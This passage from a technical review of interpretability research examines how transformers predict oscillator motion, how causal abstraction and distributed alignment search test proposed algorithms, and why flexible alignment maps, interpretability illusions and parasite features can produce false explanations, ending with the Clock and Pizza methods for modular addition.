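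With ω₀ = 2, Δt = 0.5 and a weight at x = 1 with v = 0, AΔt has rows (0, 0.5) and (−2, 0), so the first-order prediction for (x, v) is (1, 0) + (0, −2) = (1, −2). Because this is both the first-order Taylor expansion and the simplest linear multistep method, Kantamneni and colleagues used the cube of AΔt to tell the two methods apart. The third-order Taylor expansion gives (0.5, −1.667).

Without friction, e^(AΔt) has rows (cos θ, sin θ/ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin θ, cos θ), where θ = ω₀Δt is the number of radians the oscillation advances in one step. Here θ = 1, and the exact answer is (0.540, −1.683).

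The third-order answer is close because the step is short, about a sixth of a period. Over half a period the exact answer is (−1, 0), while the third-order expansion gives (−3.93, 4.05). Half of the training series had steps longer than that. A Taylor expansion needs terms up to the eighteenth order to place this weight within 0.01 of its exact position after a full period. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that the two approximate methods work only for small steps. One of their models had a mean squared error of only 0.00035, which is strong evidence against a third-order expansion even without training a probe.

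Energy gives another check on the outputs. The oscillator's energy per unit mass is ½v² + ½ω₀²x², which is 2 in the example and should stay at 2 without friction. The first-order step doubles it to 4, the third-order step lowers it to 1.89, and the exact step preserves it. The outputs of a network that used either approximation would therefore show that approximation's energy error.

A network can use the matrix exponential method without computing an exponential. Three successive states are normally enough to determine the one matrix that turns the first into the second and the second into the third, and that matrix is e^(AΔt). The method is therefore the slope method from regression with a matrix in place of w. It is also the textbook solution applied to a single step. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer unlikely to use the textbook solution, but the two differ only in whether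 the calculation starts from the first state or the latest one.

### Scores without friction

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (R² of a linear probe) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Explained variance (reverse probe) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Intervention success | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

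The matrix exponential did best on every test. The encoding and explained-variance scores are each the highest among the 25 models, so they show each method at its best and may come from different models. The correlations cover all 25 models, so network size may account for part of them. The difference between the correlations is also uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap. With 25 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.49 to 0.88, and the interval around 0.89 from about 0.76 to 0.95.

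The explained-variance comparison is slightly biased towards the matrix exponential. Without friction, e^(AΔt) contains three different numbers that vary between series, while AΔt and its cube contain two each, so a reverse probe from e^(AΔt) has one more number with which to predict the hidden state. Giving the other two reverse probes an additional term, like the w² in the regression case, would make the comparison fairer. The gap between 0.78 and 0.53 may well remain, but nobody has checked.

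These results do not fully meet the third criterion, which requires the intermediate to explain almost all the variance of some hidden state. Even in the best model, 22% of the variance remained unexplained.

### Making the models act as if time ran differently

The intervention score comes from a milder edit than the one in the regression experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues again replaced the hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction, but they calculated that prediction from each series' true intermediate instead of a changed one. A network that needs only e^(AΔt) from that hidden state should still work. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models (0.72) predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 of 25 (0.44) for each of the other two methods. Its errors were also about ten times smaller.

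A network could do better than guessing even with much of its method damaged. Still, the test shows that the part of the hidden state predictable from e^(AΔt) is enough for useful predictions in most models. But the inserted state contains nothing about the current x and v, so those must reach the output by another route, such as the residual connections that carry each layer's input past that layer. Some of the seven models that failed may lack such a route.

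In a second edit, the researchers changed the intermediates by multiplying Δt by a random factor with an average of 1, then repeated the insertion. If the network uses e^(AΔt), it should predict the next state as though the series had the new time step. In the example, halving Δt from 0.5 to 0.25 should change the output from (0.540, −1.683) to (0.878, −0.959). Raising ω₀ from 2 to 3 instead should give (0.071, −2.992).

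The researchers report the Δt experiment for two four-layer models. One had hidden states of length 8 and was the model whose hidden states the matrix exponential explained best. The other, with hidden states of length 4, was the best case for both AΔt and its cube. Edits based on the matrix exponential worked best in both models, and the results were similar when the researchers changed ω₀ or both ω₀ and Δt. The second model makes this more convincing because they chose it to favour the rival methods. This is the study's best evidence that a transformer uses something very close to e^(AΔt), at least in these two networks.

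### Why the rival methods also scored well

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the 0.66 score for AΔt, which would look respectable on its own, was a byproduct of the matrix exponential. They generated artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt) alone and ran the encoding and explained-variance tests for the other two methods on them. The scores were still close to those from the real transformers.

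The researchers attribute this to e^(AΔt) being a sum of powers of AΔt. The range of time steps probably matters too. The entries of AΔt are proportional to θ, and two entries of e^(AΔt) are proportional to sin θ. When θ is spread evenly over a full period, θ and sin θ have a correlation of −0.78, so a linear probe can predict one fairly well from the other.

They describe this control only for states built from the matrix exponential. The opposite control would build states from AΔt and score e^(AΔt) on them. If it scored about 0.84, the encoding test could not show which quantity the network had computed. The case for the matrix exponential would then rest on the edits and the accuracy of the outputs, which are better evidence than the encoding test.

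Energy could also be a byproduct. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) prompted pretrained language models to forecast physical systems and found features in their hidden states that correlated with energy. A gradient analysis, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, suggested that the forecasts relied heavily on those features. But none of the three methods here calculates energy, and a network that applies e^(AΔt) conserves it automatically. Editing the encoded energy would be more informative. For an oscillator without friction, raising it should make the forecast swings larger without changing their frequency.

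### What friction changes

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the analysis on oscillators with friction. They used 5,000 series of 32 states and much shorter time steps, at most a thirteenth of a period, so that the motion would not die out too soon. The scores below are for the underdamped case, in which the weight still swings as it slows down.

| Method | Encoding | Correlation with performance | Explained variance |
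|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The matrix exponential's advantage over linear multistep almost disappeared. All the intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states, and the researchers give no intervention score for these models. They conclude that their result for the frictionless case may not generalise.

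One of the three possible explanations they offer is that the networks used a method that was not on the list. Another is that friction brings every series towards zero, so an imprecise method is good enough later on. This second explanation is plausible because, with an average time step and medium friction, the swings shrink to about 2% of their starting size by the end of a series, and any method that predicts roughly zero then has a tiny error. The encodings also faded as the series went on, whereas in regression they improved.

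Their remaining explanation is that friction gives the network more to store, because it raises the number of varying entries from two to three in AΔt, from two to four in its cube, and from three to four in e^(AΔt). One extra entry in e^(AΔt) seems too little to explain why the matrix exponential's share of the variance fell from 0.78 to 0.16.

The shorter time steps also made the methods harder to distinguish. When Δt is small, e^(AΔt) is nearly I + AΔt, where I is the identity matrix, so a probe that finds one will nearly always find the other. Even at the longest time step, and ignoring friction, a third-order expansion is off by only about 0.002 for a weight that starts at x = 1. The experiment therefore changed both the friction and the range of Δt. Frictionless series with the same short steps would show how much of the drop comes from each.

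Models trained only on underdamped series could also predict overdamped ones, in which friction is so strong that the weight returns to rest without swinging. The textbook formula for the underdamped case contains sines and cosines, while the overdamped formula contains only exponentials. Kantamneni and colleagues took this generalization as a sign that the models use a numerical method that covers both cases.

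### A method that was not on the list

At least one exact method was missing from the three. Going forward one step, the matrix exponential gives xₙ₊₁ = cos θ·xₙ + (sin θ/ω₀)·vₙ. Going back one step reverses the sign of the sine, so xₙ₋₁ = cos θ·xₙ − (sin θ/ω₀)·vₙ. Adding the two equations removes the velocity:

xₙ₊₁ = 2cos θ·xₙ − xₙ₋₁

The same rule holds for v. In the example, the position one step before x = 1 was 0.540, so the rule predicts that the next position is 2 × 0.540 × 1 − 0.540 = 0.540, which is correct. *On the exact discretization of the classical harmonic oscillator equation* (Cieśliński, 2009) gives this recurrence as the simplest of several equivalent exact forms.

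The recurrence predicts the next position without using velocity. Its intermediate is 2cos θ, which a network can get from three earlier positions as (xₙ + xₙ₋₂)/xₙ₋₁. The recurrence differs from a linear multistep method, which has fixed weights and uses AΔt, because the weight 2cos θ depends on the oscillator. It also differs from the matrix exponential method, because it uses two earlier states and one number instead of one state and a matrix. But 2cos θ is the sum of the two diagonal entries of e^(AΔt), so anyone who has the matrix can compute the recurrence's intermediate from it.

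This causes trouble for the tests. Suppose a network uses the recurrence and one of its hidden states varies only with 2cos θ:

- A linear probe for e^(AΔt) would recover both diagonal entries perfectly and the other two entries not at all, because cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated over a full period.
- A reverse probe from e^(AΔt) would explain all the variance of that hidden state, more than the 0.78 in the real models.
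- Replacing the hidden state with the reverse probe's prediction would change nothing, so the network would pass the milder edit with no loss of accuracy.

The encoding score of 0.84 gives some protection, because such a network would probably score lower. The best real model seems to encode more than 2cos θ, but that does not show which of the encoded numbers it uses.

Changing Δt can distinguish the methods. If the edit halves Δt in the example, the recurrence network uses the new value of 2cos θ, 1.755, but still multiplies and subtracts the states it received. Its output is (1.215, −1.683), while the matrix exponential method gives (0.878, −0.959). For small changes in Δt, both outputs would be more accurate than guessing, so a researcher trying to identify the method should compare the edited output with each method's prediction for each series.

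Any weighted average of the recurrence's answer and the matrix exponential's answer is also exact, so there are many other exact methods. On noise-free series like those in the oscillator study, the unedited outputs of all these methods are identical. With noisy data they would differ, because input errors affect each method differently.

Friction adds one more number to the recurrence:

xₙ₊₁ = 2e^(−γΔt)cos(ωΔt)·xₙ − e^(−2γΔt)·xₙ₋₁

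where ω = √(ω₀² − γ²). This follows from a general fact about 2×2 matrices, that the square of a matrix M equals its diagonal sum times M, minus its determinant. In the overdamped case the cosine becomes a hyperbolic cosine, but the form of the rule stays the same. A network that infers the two coefficients from earlier states would therefore handle overdamped series after training only on underdamped ones, as the real models did. It would also need to store two numbers instead of the four in e^(AΔt). No experiment shows that the models with friction use this rule, but it is an obvious candidate to add to the list and to test with probes and edits for the two coefficients.

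### Attention can learn the recurrence

Transformers learn this recurrence in a simplified setting. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, studied a single attention layer that predicts the next state in a sequence where each step rotates the state by the same unknown angle. Their attention was linear, so it used the dot products between states directly, without the softmax that usually turns them into positive weights summing to 1.

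If the states are points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product of two successive states is cos θ. One attention head can therefore weight the latest state by twice its dot product with the state before it, and weight that earlier state by minus its dot product with itself. The sum is 2cos θ·sₙ − sₙ₋₁, which is the recurrence. For states with more dimensions, the network needs one such head for each pair of dimensions.

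Sander and colleagues proved that this solution has zero error. Under their assumptions, it is essentially the only exact solution when the layer has fewer heads than the states have dimensions. With more heads, the layer can instead estimate the rotation and apply it to the latest state, which is equivalent to the matrix exponential method. So the number of heads can determine which method a network learns. In an experiment with ten dimensions and eight heads, training from random weights reached almost zero error and produced the weights the theory predicts for the recurrence.

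Although the oscillator transformers had only one head per layer, they also had MLPs and up to five layers, so they could have done the calculation without the recurrence. The pair (x, v/ω₀) moves around a circle, but the networks received (x, v), which traces an ellipse whose shape changes with ω₀. The dot products of these states therefore do not give cos θ directly. Sander and colleagues also found that adding the softmax prevented their model from learning the underlying mapping.

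### Attention as an autoregressive operator

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of earlier values, so the recurrence is an autoregressive model with two terms. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) treat attention as an autoregressive mechanism. They trained a single softmax head, with no MLP and no skip connection around the attention, to predict the next position of one lightly damped oscillator from two successive positions.

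Softmax weights are always positive, so one head can flip the sign of its whole output but cannot add one position while subtracting the other. The recurrence always subtracts xₙ₋₁, so one head can compute it only if the coefficient of xₙ is negative too. This requires a negative cosine, which means a time step between a quarter and three quarters of a period.

The experiments agreed with this prediction. For a stiff spring, with a step of 0.28 periods, both weights were negative (about −0.4 and −0.98), and the head reproduced the motion. For a spring a quarter as stiff, the step was only 0.14 periods, and the weights had to be about 1.24 and −0.98. The head produced a curve that was too smooth and had the wrong frequency. Two heads with opposite signs solved the problem.

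The limitation does not apply to the oscillator transformers of Kantamneni and colleagues, because those networks had direct connections, and one is enough to restore the missing sign. For example, if the direct connection contributes 2.22·xₙ and the head multiplies the average of xₙ and xₙ₋₁ by −1.96, the total is 1.24·xₙ − 0.98·xₙ₋₁, as the softer spring requires. Duthé and colleagues caution that their result is specific to a single head working alone. Their network also learned one oscillator at a time and could store its weights permanently, while the networks of Kantamneni and colleagues had to work out the weights for each series.

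In their introduction, Duthé and colleagues credit Kantamneni and colleagues with showing that attention acts as a "convex, data-driven autoregressive operator" with spectral limitations. "Convex" means that the attention weights are positive and add up to 1. This result is Duthé and colleagues' own, and it appears in neither the original preprint nor the journal version of the earlier study, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024). In both versions, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, and they don't analyse the signs or the sum of the attention weights. A reader who relied on Duthé and colleagues' summary would misunderstand which method the earlier study supports.

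Their other experiments suggest that hiding the velocity is a better way to separate the recurrence from the matrix exponential. They trained a transformer on two masses joined by springs, a system whose full state has four numbers (two positions and two velocities). When the network received the position of only one mass, three past values were too few to recover the two frequencies of the motion, but four were enough. A recurrence would need four, one for each number in the full state.

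A transformer trained on the positions of a single oscillator could apply the recurrence directly. To use the matrix exponential, it would first have to compute the velocity, vₙ = ω₀(cos θ·xₙ − xₙ₋₁)/sin θ, which a researcher could probe for and edit. If changing the encoded velocity but not the positions shifted the next predicted position by sin θ/ω₀ times the change in velocity, the network would be using the matrix exponential. If the prediction stayed the same even though a probe could read the velocity, the recurrence would be the more likely method.

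## Swapping intermediates between inputs: causal abstraction and what it can prove

The oscillator experiments edited one intermediate at a time. Many proposed algorithms have several, and a network that runs such an algorithm should respond correctly when any of them are edited, alone or together. To test this, researchers make matching edits in the network and in the algorithm, then compare the outputs.

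The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction. It uses a translation that assigns a state of the algorithm to every state of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if editing the network and then translating the result always gives the same state as translating first and then making the corresponding edit in the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that real networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers measure how often it holds.

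### One swap worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄) for four items. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediates, L (whether x₁ and x₂ match) and R (whether x₃ and x₄ match), and outputs true when L and R agree.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. For example, the base could be (a, a, b, c), where L is true, R is false and the answer is false. The source could be (d, e, f, f), where L is false, R is true and the answer is also false. If the algorithm runs on the base but L takes its value from the source, L and R are both false, so the answer becomes true. Neither input gives this answer alone, so copying the source's whole hidden state into the base's run would not produce it.

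To make the same swap in a network, the researcher has to know which part of the hidden state holds L. Suppose the network represents L by a number l, which is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if not, and R by a number r in the same way. It stores them mixed together in two neurons:

h₁ = 0.8l − 0.6r

h₂ = 0.6l + 0.8r

The later layers answer true when l and r have the same sign. To swap l between two inputs, the researcher first applies an alignment map to both hidden states. Here the map is the rotation l = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and r = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The researcher then swaps l and applies the inverse map to get back to neurons. Swapping the first neuron instead would not work, because that neuron holds parts of both l and r.

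| Hidden state | (h₁, h₂) | (l, r) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, −1) | false |
| Source | (−1.4, 0.2) | (−1, 1) | false |
| Base with the source's h₁ | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−1.24, 0.68) | false |
| Base with the source's l | (−0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) | true |

A researcher who only tried swapping single neurons would have wrongly concluded that this network does not use the algorithm.

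### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance for a real network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger and colleagues, learns it by gradient descent. The researcher first decides how many coordinates of the re-described hidden state to reserve for each intermediate. The remaining coordinates hold activity that the algorithm ignores, as Grant and colleagues explain. Then the researcher repeats four steps:

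1. Pick a base, a source and the intermediates to swap.
2. Run the algorithm with that swap to get the target answer.
3. Run the network on the base, swapping the reserved coordinates.
4. Adjust the alignment map, but not the network's weights, to make the target answer more probable.

The final score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment, they trained each map on 1,280,000 swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. A third of the swaps replaced L, a third R and a third both. Since half of the swaps leave the right answer unchanged, a network that did not respond to them would score 50%.

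Ordinary DAS requires a manual search for the right number of coordinates. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number together with the rotation.

Geiger and colleagues' network answered the equality task perfectly, and DAS found an alignment for L and R with an IIA of 100%. But a perfect IIA does not show that the network has already computed L at that layer. A network whose hidden state only holds all four items, leaving both comparisons to later layers, would also score 100%, because copying x₁ and x₂ together from the source changes L just as the algorithm requires.

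Geiger and colleagues found a real case of this in a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. Using DAS, they found a part of the hidden state that behaved, with an IIA of 100%, like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split this part in two, with one word's identity in each half, so the model had stored the two words there, not the relation between them. In the equality network, L and R did not split into the separate items, which is good evidence that the network had made the comparisons by that point.

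IIA also ignores the algorithm's steps because, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, it uses only the algorithm's output after a swap. They therefore trained alignments without any algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the option labels and states that a swap should replace the base's label with the one in the source's position. On a standard benchmark, this did about as well as training with a full algorithm. So a high IIA for "the position of the correct option" is evidence about that variable's effect, but not about how the model found the option.

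### With unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which makes the test empty for such unrestricted maps, has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer, which, as discussed earlier, is almost certain for transformers.
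3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes the network produce it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there are invertible maps, one per layer, under which every swap in the network gives the same output as the corresponding swap in the algorithm.

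The proof constructs such a map. It gives every input an identification number. Because no two inputs share a hidden state, the map can re-describe the hidden state of input 17 as a vector with the number 17 in every coordinate. Suppose input 17 is the base from the equality example and input 42 is the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No unedited input produces this vector, so the proof can choose which hidden state the inverse map sends it to. The two numbers identify the inputs. L is false for input 42 and R is false for input 17, so the algorithm answers true. The proof therefore chooses a hidden state from which the network also answers true, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. It does the same for every other pair. Each answer has uncountably many suitable hidden states and there are only countably many pairs, so every pair can have its own hidden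 state and the map remains invertible.

Such a map is a giant lookup table that contains the whole algorithm, so the network contributes little more than its ability to output each answer. With maps this flexible, a researcher could appear to show that one network uses two algorithms with quite different intermediates.

Like the injectivity theorem, this one does not cover networks with real-number inputs, such as the equality network. But flexible maps caused the same problem there in practice. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as alignment maps for a three-layer MLP. With linear maps, IIA for L and R dropped substantially in the third layer, suggesting that the network no longer stored them there in a simple form. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on untrained MLPs with random weights.

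Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on indirect object identification. For example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable: whether the giver was named first or second. They found nonlinear maps with an IIA of 100% for untrained Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. IIA measures only the outputs after a swap, and every swapped state passes through the inverse of the map, so a network that cannot do the task can still score this well.

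Real maps still have limits that the theorem's map does not. Sutter and colleagues tried a third equality algorithm whose only intermediate is a copy of x₁. Linear and nonlinear maps both scored about 50%. A nonlinear map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1,280,000 never got above 55%, even on its training data. The hidden states of 1,280,000 sampled inputs were all different, but those with the same L and R were often extremely close together, which made it hard for a map to recover x₁.

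### Three ways to restrict the test

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a lookup table for a large number of inputs. Muratore and Mathis restrict their method to linear maps for this reason. Results from training give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout training and even before it began. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end.

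But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store intermediates linearly, and some are known not to. For those networks, a linear map can fail even when the proposed algorithm is right. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the accuracy of the unedited model, so the maps may do some of the task themselves, as a probe can. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively convincing but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

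Testing on new inputs is a more direct way to rule out a lookup table. In Sutter and colleagues' main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map scored reasonably high. This is one model and one task, but it is the study's clearest separation between a trained and an untrained network. The test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised, which here included the names.

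Researchers should also report the same map's score on untrained networks, as they do for probes. For nonlinear maps tested on familiar names, that baseline was 100%, so a perfect score on a trained model would not have been evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

### Interpretability illusions

Two problems remain even with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older one, which a 2023 study by Makelov, Lange and colleagues called an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires one direction in the hidden state that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction that does not distinguish the inputs but would change the output if activated.

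For example, let a hidden state be (d, s). The entry d is 1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but no later layer reads it. The entry s is 0 on every natural input, so the network normally reaches its answers by some other route, but a positive s would make it answer "yes". Suppose we take a "no" base, (−1, 0), and a "yes" source, (1, 0), and swap only the part along the direction halfway between d and s. That part is (−0.5, −0.5) in the base and (0.5, 0.5) in the source, so the edited state is (0, 1) and the network answers "yes". The swap has used d to set s, which the network never does, so it only appears to have found where the network stores the answer.

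Makelov and colleagues considered such edits unfaithful because they rely on directions that later layers ignore. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that genuine representations can also point partly in such directions. Suppose an earlier layer writes (1, 1) for "yes" and (−1, −1) for "no", and the next layer reads only s. The network then stores the answer exactly along the halfway direction, even though the next layer ignores half of what is written there. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating edits, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

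The reply is right that an unread direction does not by itself make an edit misleading. The earlier check for activations outside their natural range distinguishes these two examples, because on ordinary inputs s is always 0 in the illusion but 1 or −1 in the genuine case.

### Parasite features

That check fails if the network uses the second direction for something else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an English language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron with no outgoing connections, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The model's behaviour does not change on any input, so gender still has no influence on the verb.

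We can now test the absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". We write the hidden state as (g, n), where g is the new neuron and n is the direction the model uses for number, with a positive n producing "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −2), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (1, −2). We can choose an invertible linear map so that a swap takes the difference in g, source minus base, multiplies it by (1, 2), and adds the result to the base's hidden state. With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference is 2, so the edited state is (−1, −2) + (2, 4) = (1, 2), and the model continues with "are". Swapping the other way adds (−2, −4) and leaves the verb singular, as the algorithm predicts. The edit reads gender from one direction and writes it into another, which the model does not do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call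 the result a parasite feature.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it cannot amplify the difference. With these numbers, a swap along the direction halfway between g and n would raise n only from −2 to −1, so the verb would stay singular. But if the neuron's values were −5 and 5, the same swap would raise n to 3, and the model would continue with "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that one can always find a parasite feature with a linear map if some direction separates the two kinds of input cleanly, another controls the output, and the hidden states are not too spread out or too close to the boundary between outputs. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

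Their experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the hidden state and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, one of which the researchers swap. The experiments used real models with no added neuron.

For the gender task, the swaps worked in Pythia-1B across many layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, they raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12. A plain rotation, the standard choice in DAS, can therefore make gender falsely appear to control the verb's number.

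Nobody would propose that algorithm, so the false result is harmless. The other experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a standard benchmark suggests it might compute whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model does compute the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did, most successfully at layer 20.

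Three checks suggested that it was a parasite:

- **Mapping the outputs.** The researchers moved hidden states to points across the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. The sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, the verb's agreement with a singular or plural subject, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching output.
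- **Removing the coordinates.** Without them, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and after removing random pairs of coordinates. Other parts of the network can sometimes compensate for a removal, so this result is not conclusive.
- **Trying absurd variants.** The researchers trained maps in which the carry changed the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every one worked at least 96.6% of the time.

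The last check is the most persuasive because it shows that this test would have accepted almost any claim about what the carry does. It does not rule out a carry variable, which Llama might store nonlinearly.

Numerical intermediates with precise predictions may be harder to imitate than a choice between two outputs. In the earlier regression network that uses the ratio method but holds w in an unread entry, a linear map could read that entry and adjust the stored y₁. Changing w from 0.3 to 0.5 would require raising y₁ by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in a series with x₁ = 0.5, but lowering it by 0.08 in a series with x₁ = −0.4. A linear map adds the same amount in both cases, so the swap would fail on most series.

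### Several explanations for one network

An alignment that is not a parasite may still not be the only one. DAS starts from an algorithm and then looks for it in the network, so its success does not exclude other algorithms. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, found that several algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of the same network. Researchers call this non-identifiability.

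Some algorithms that explain the same network are compatible. A network that passes the swap test for an algorithm with intermediates L and R also passes for a simpler one that has only L and does the rest in a single step. Algorithms with conflicting intermediates are a bigger problem, but swaps can sometimes distinguish them. Sutter and colleagues trained an MLP on the task "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each indicate whether a pair of items matches. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" separately and then combines them. Another computes q and "p or r", and gives the same answer on every input. With linear maps, the network matched the second algorithm better, and in the later layers the score for the first was close to chance (50%).

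The choices a researcher makes during the analysis can also change the explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuit discovery, a different kind of method that searches for the subset of a network's connections responsible for a behaviour. Mahale studied GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification, and varied seven choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the result. Every option came from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement described which layers were responsible and how many components were involved.

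Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit large enough to report. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common statement (41.1%) was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the next most common (28.5%) was that late layers were. Using the same scoring metric throughout lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%.

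Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The combinations that survived were also an uneven sample, since about half used the same one of the four metrics. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information. The study covers one small model and one task.

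Mahale did not vary alignment maps, but searching for an alignment involves similar choices, including the layer, the position in the sequence, the number of coordinates and the kind of map. A researcher who reports only the best combination for the preferred algorithm should search just as thoroughly for alignments with rival algorithms.

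## Addition in language models: one algorithm or many heuristics

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from scratch. Pretrained language models learn to add while learning to predict text, and researchers disagree about whether they use one algorithm or many rules of thumb. The proposed algorithm is the trigonometric method, now called the Clock, that Nanda and colleagues found in small transformers trained on modular addition (adding and taking the remainder).

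### The Clock and the Pizza

On a twelve-hour clock, each number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees. To add 8 and 6, the Clock method adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2. Because the network stores cosines and sines, it needs products to add two angles:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

There is a similar formula for the sine.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a rival method called the Pizza. It also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is 0.87 from the centre, in the direction 210°. For 3 + 11, which also gives 2, it is 0.5 from the centre, in the direction 30°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do those of all other pairs that give 2. Doubling either direction gives 60°, the angle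 of the right answer. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The Pizza algorithm does not work well for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

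Both methods give a score to each possible answer c. For a circle with angle θ between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor does not change which answer scores highest, but it lowers the Pizza method's confidence when a and b are far apart. The scores therefore distinguish the two methods even when all their answers agree. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and built two measures on this difference.

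Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. It was 0.17 in a network with constant attention and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients should be perfectly symmetric. Gradient symmetricity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other.

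These results fit the idea that ordinary attention can multiply its inputs, as the Clock requires, while constant attention cannot. As attention was gradually turned on, the trained networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, which would have looked like a good fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

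In one study, only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for whether their embeddings (the vectors a network assigns to its input numbers) formed a circle. Other networks arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and the study does not explain what methods those networks used.

### Are they really two methods?

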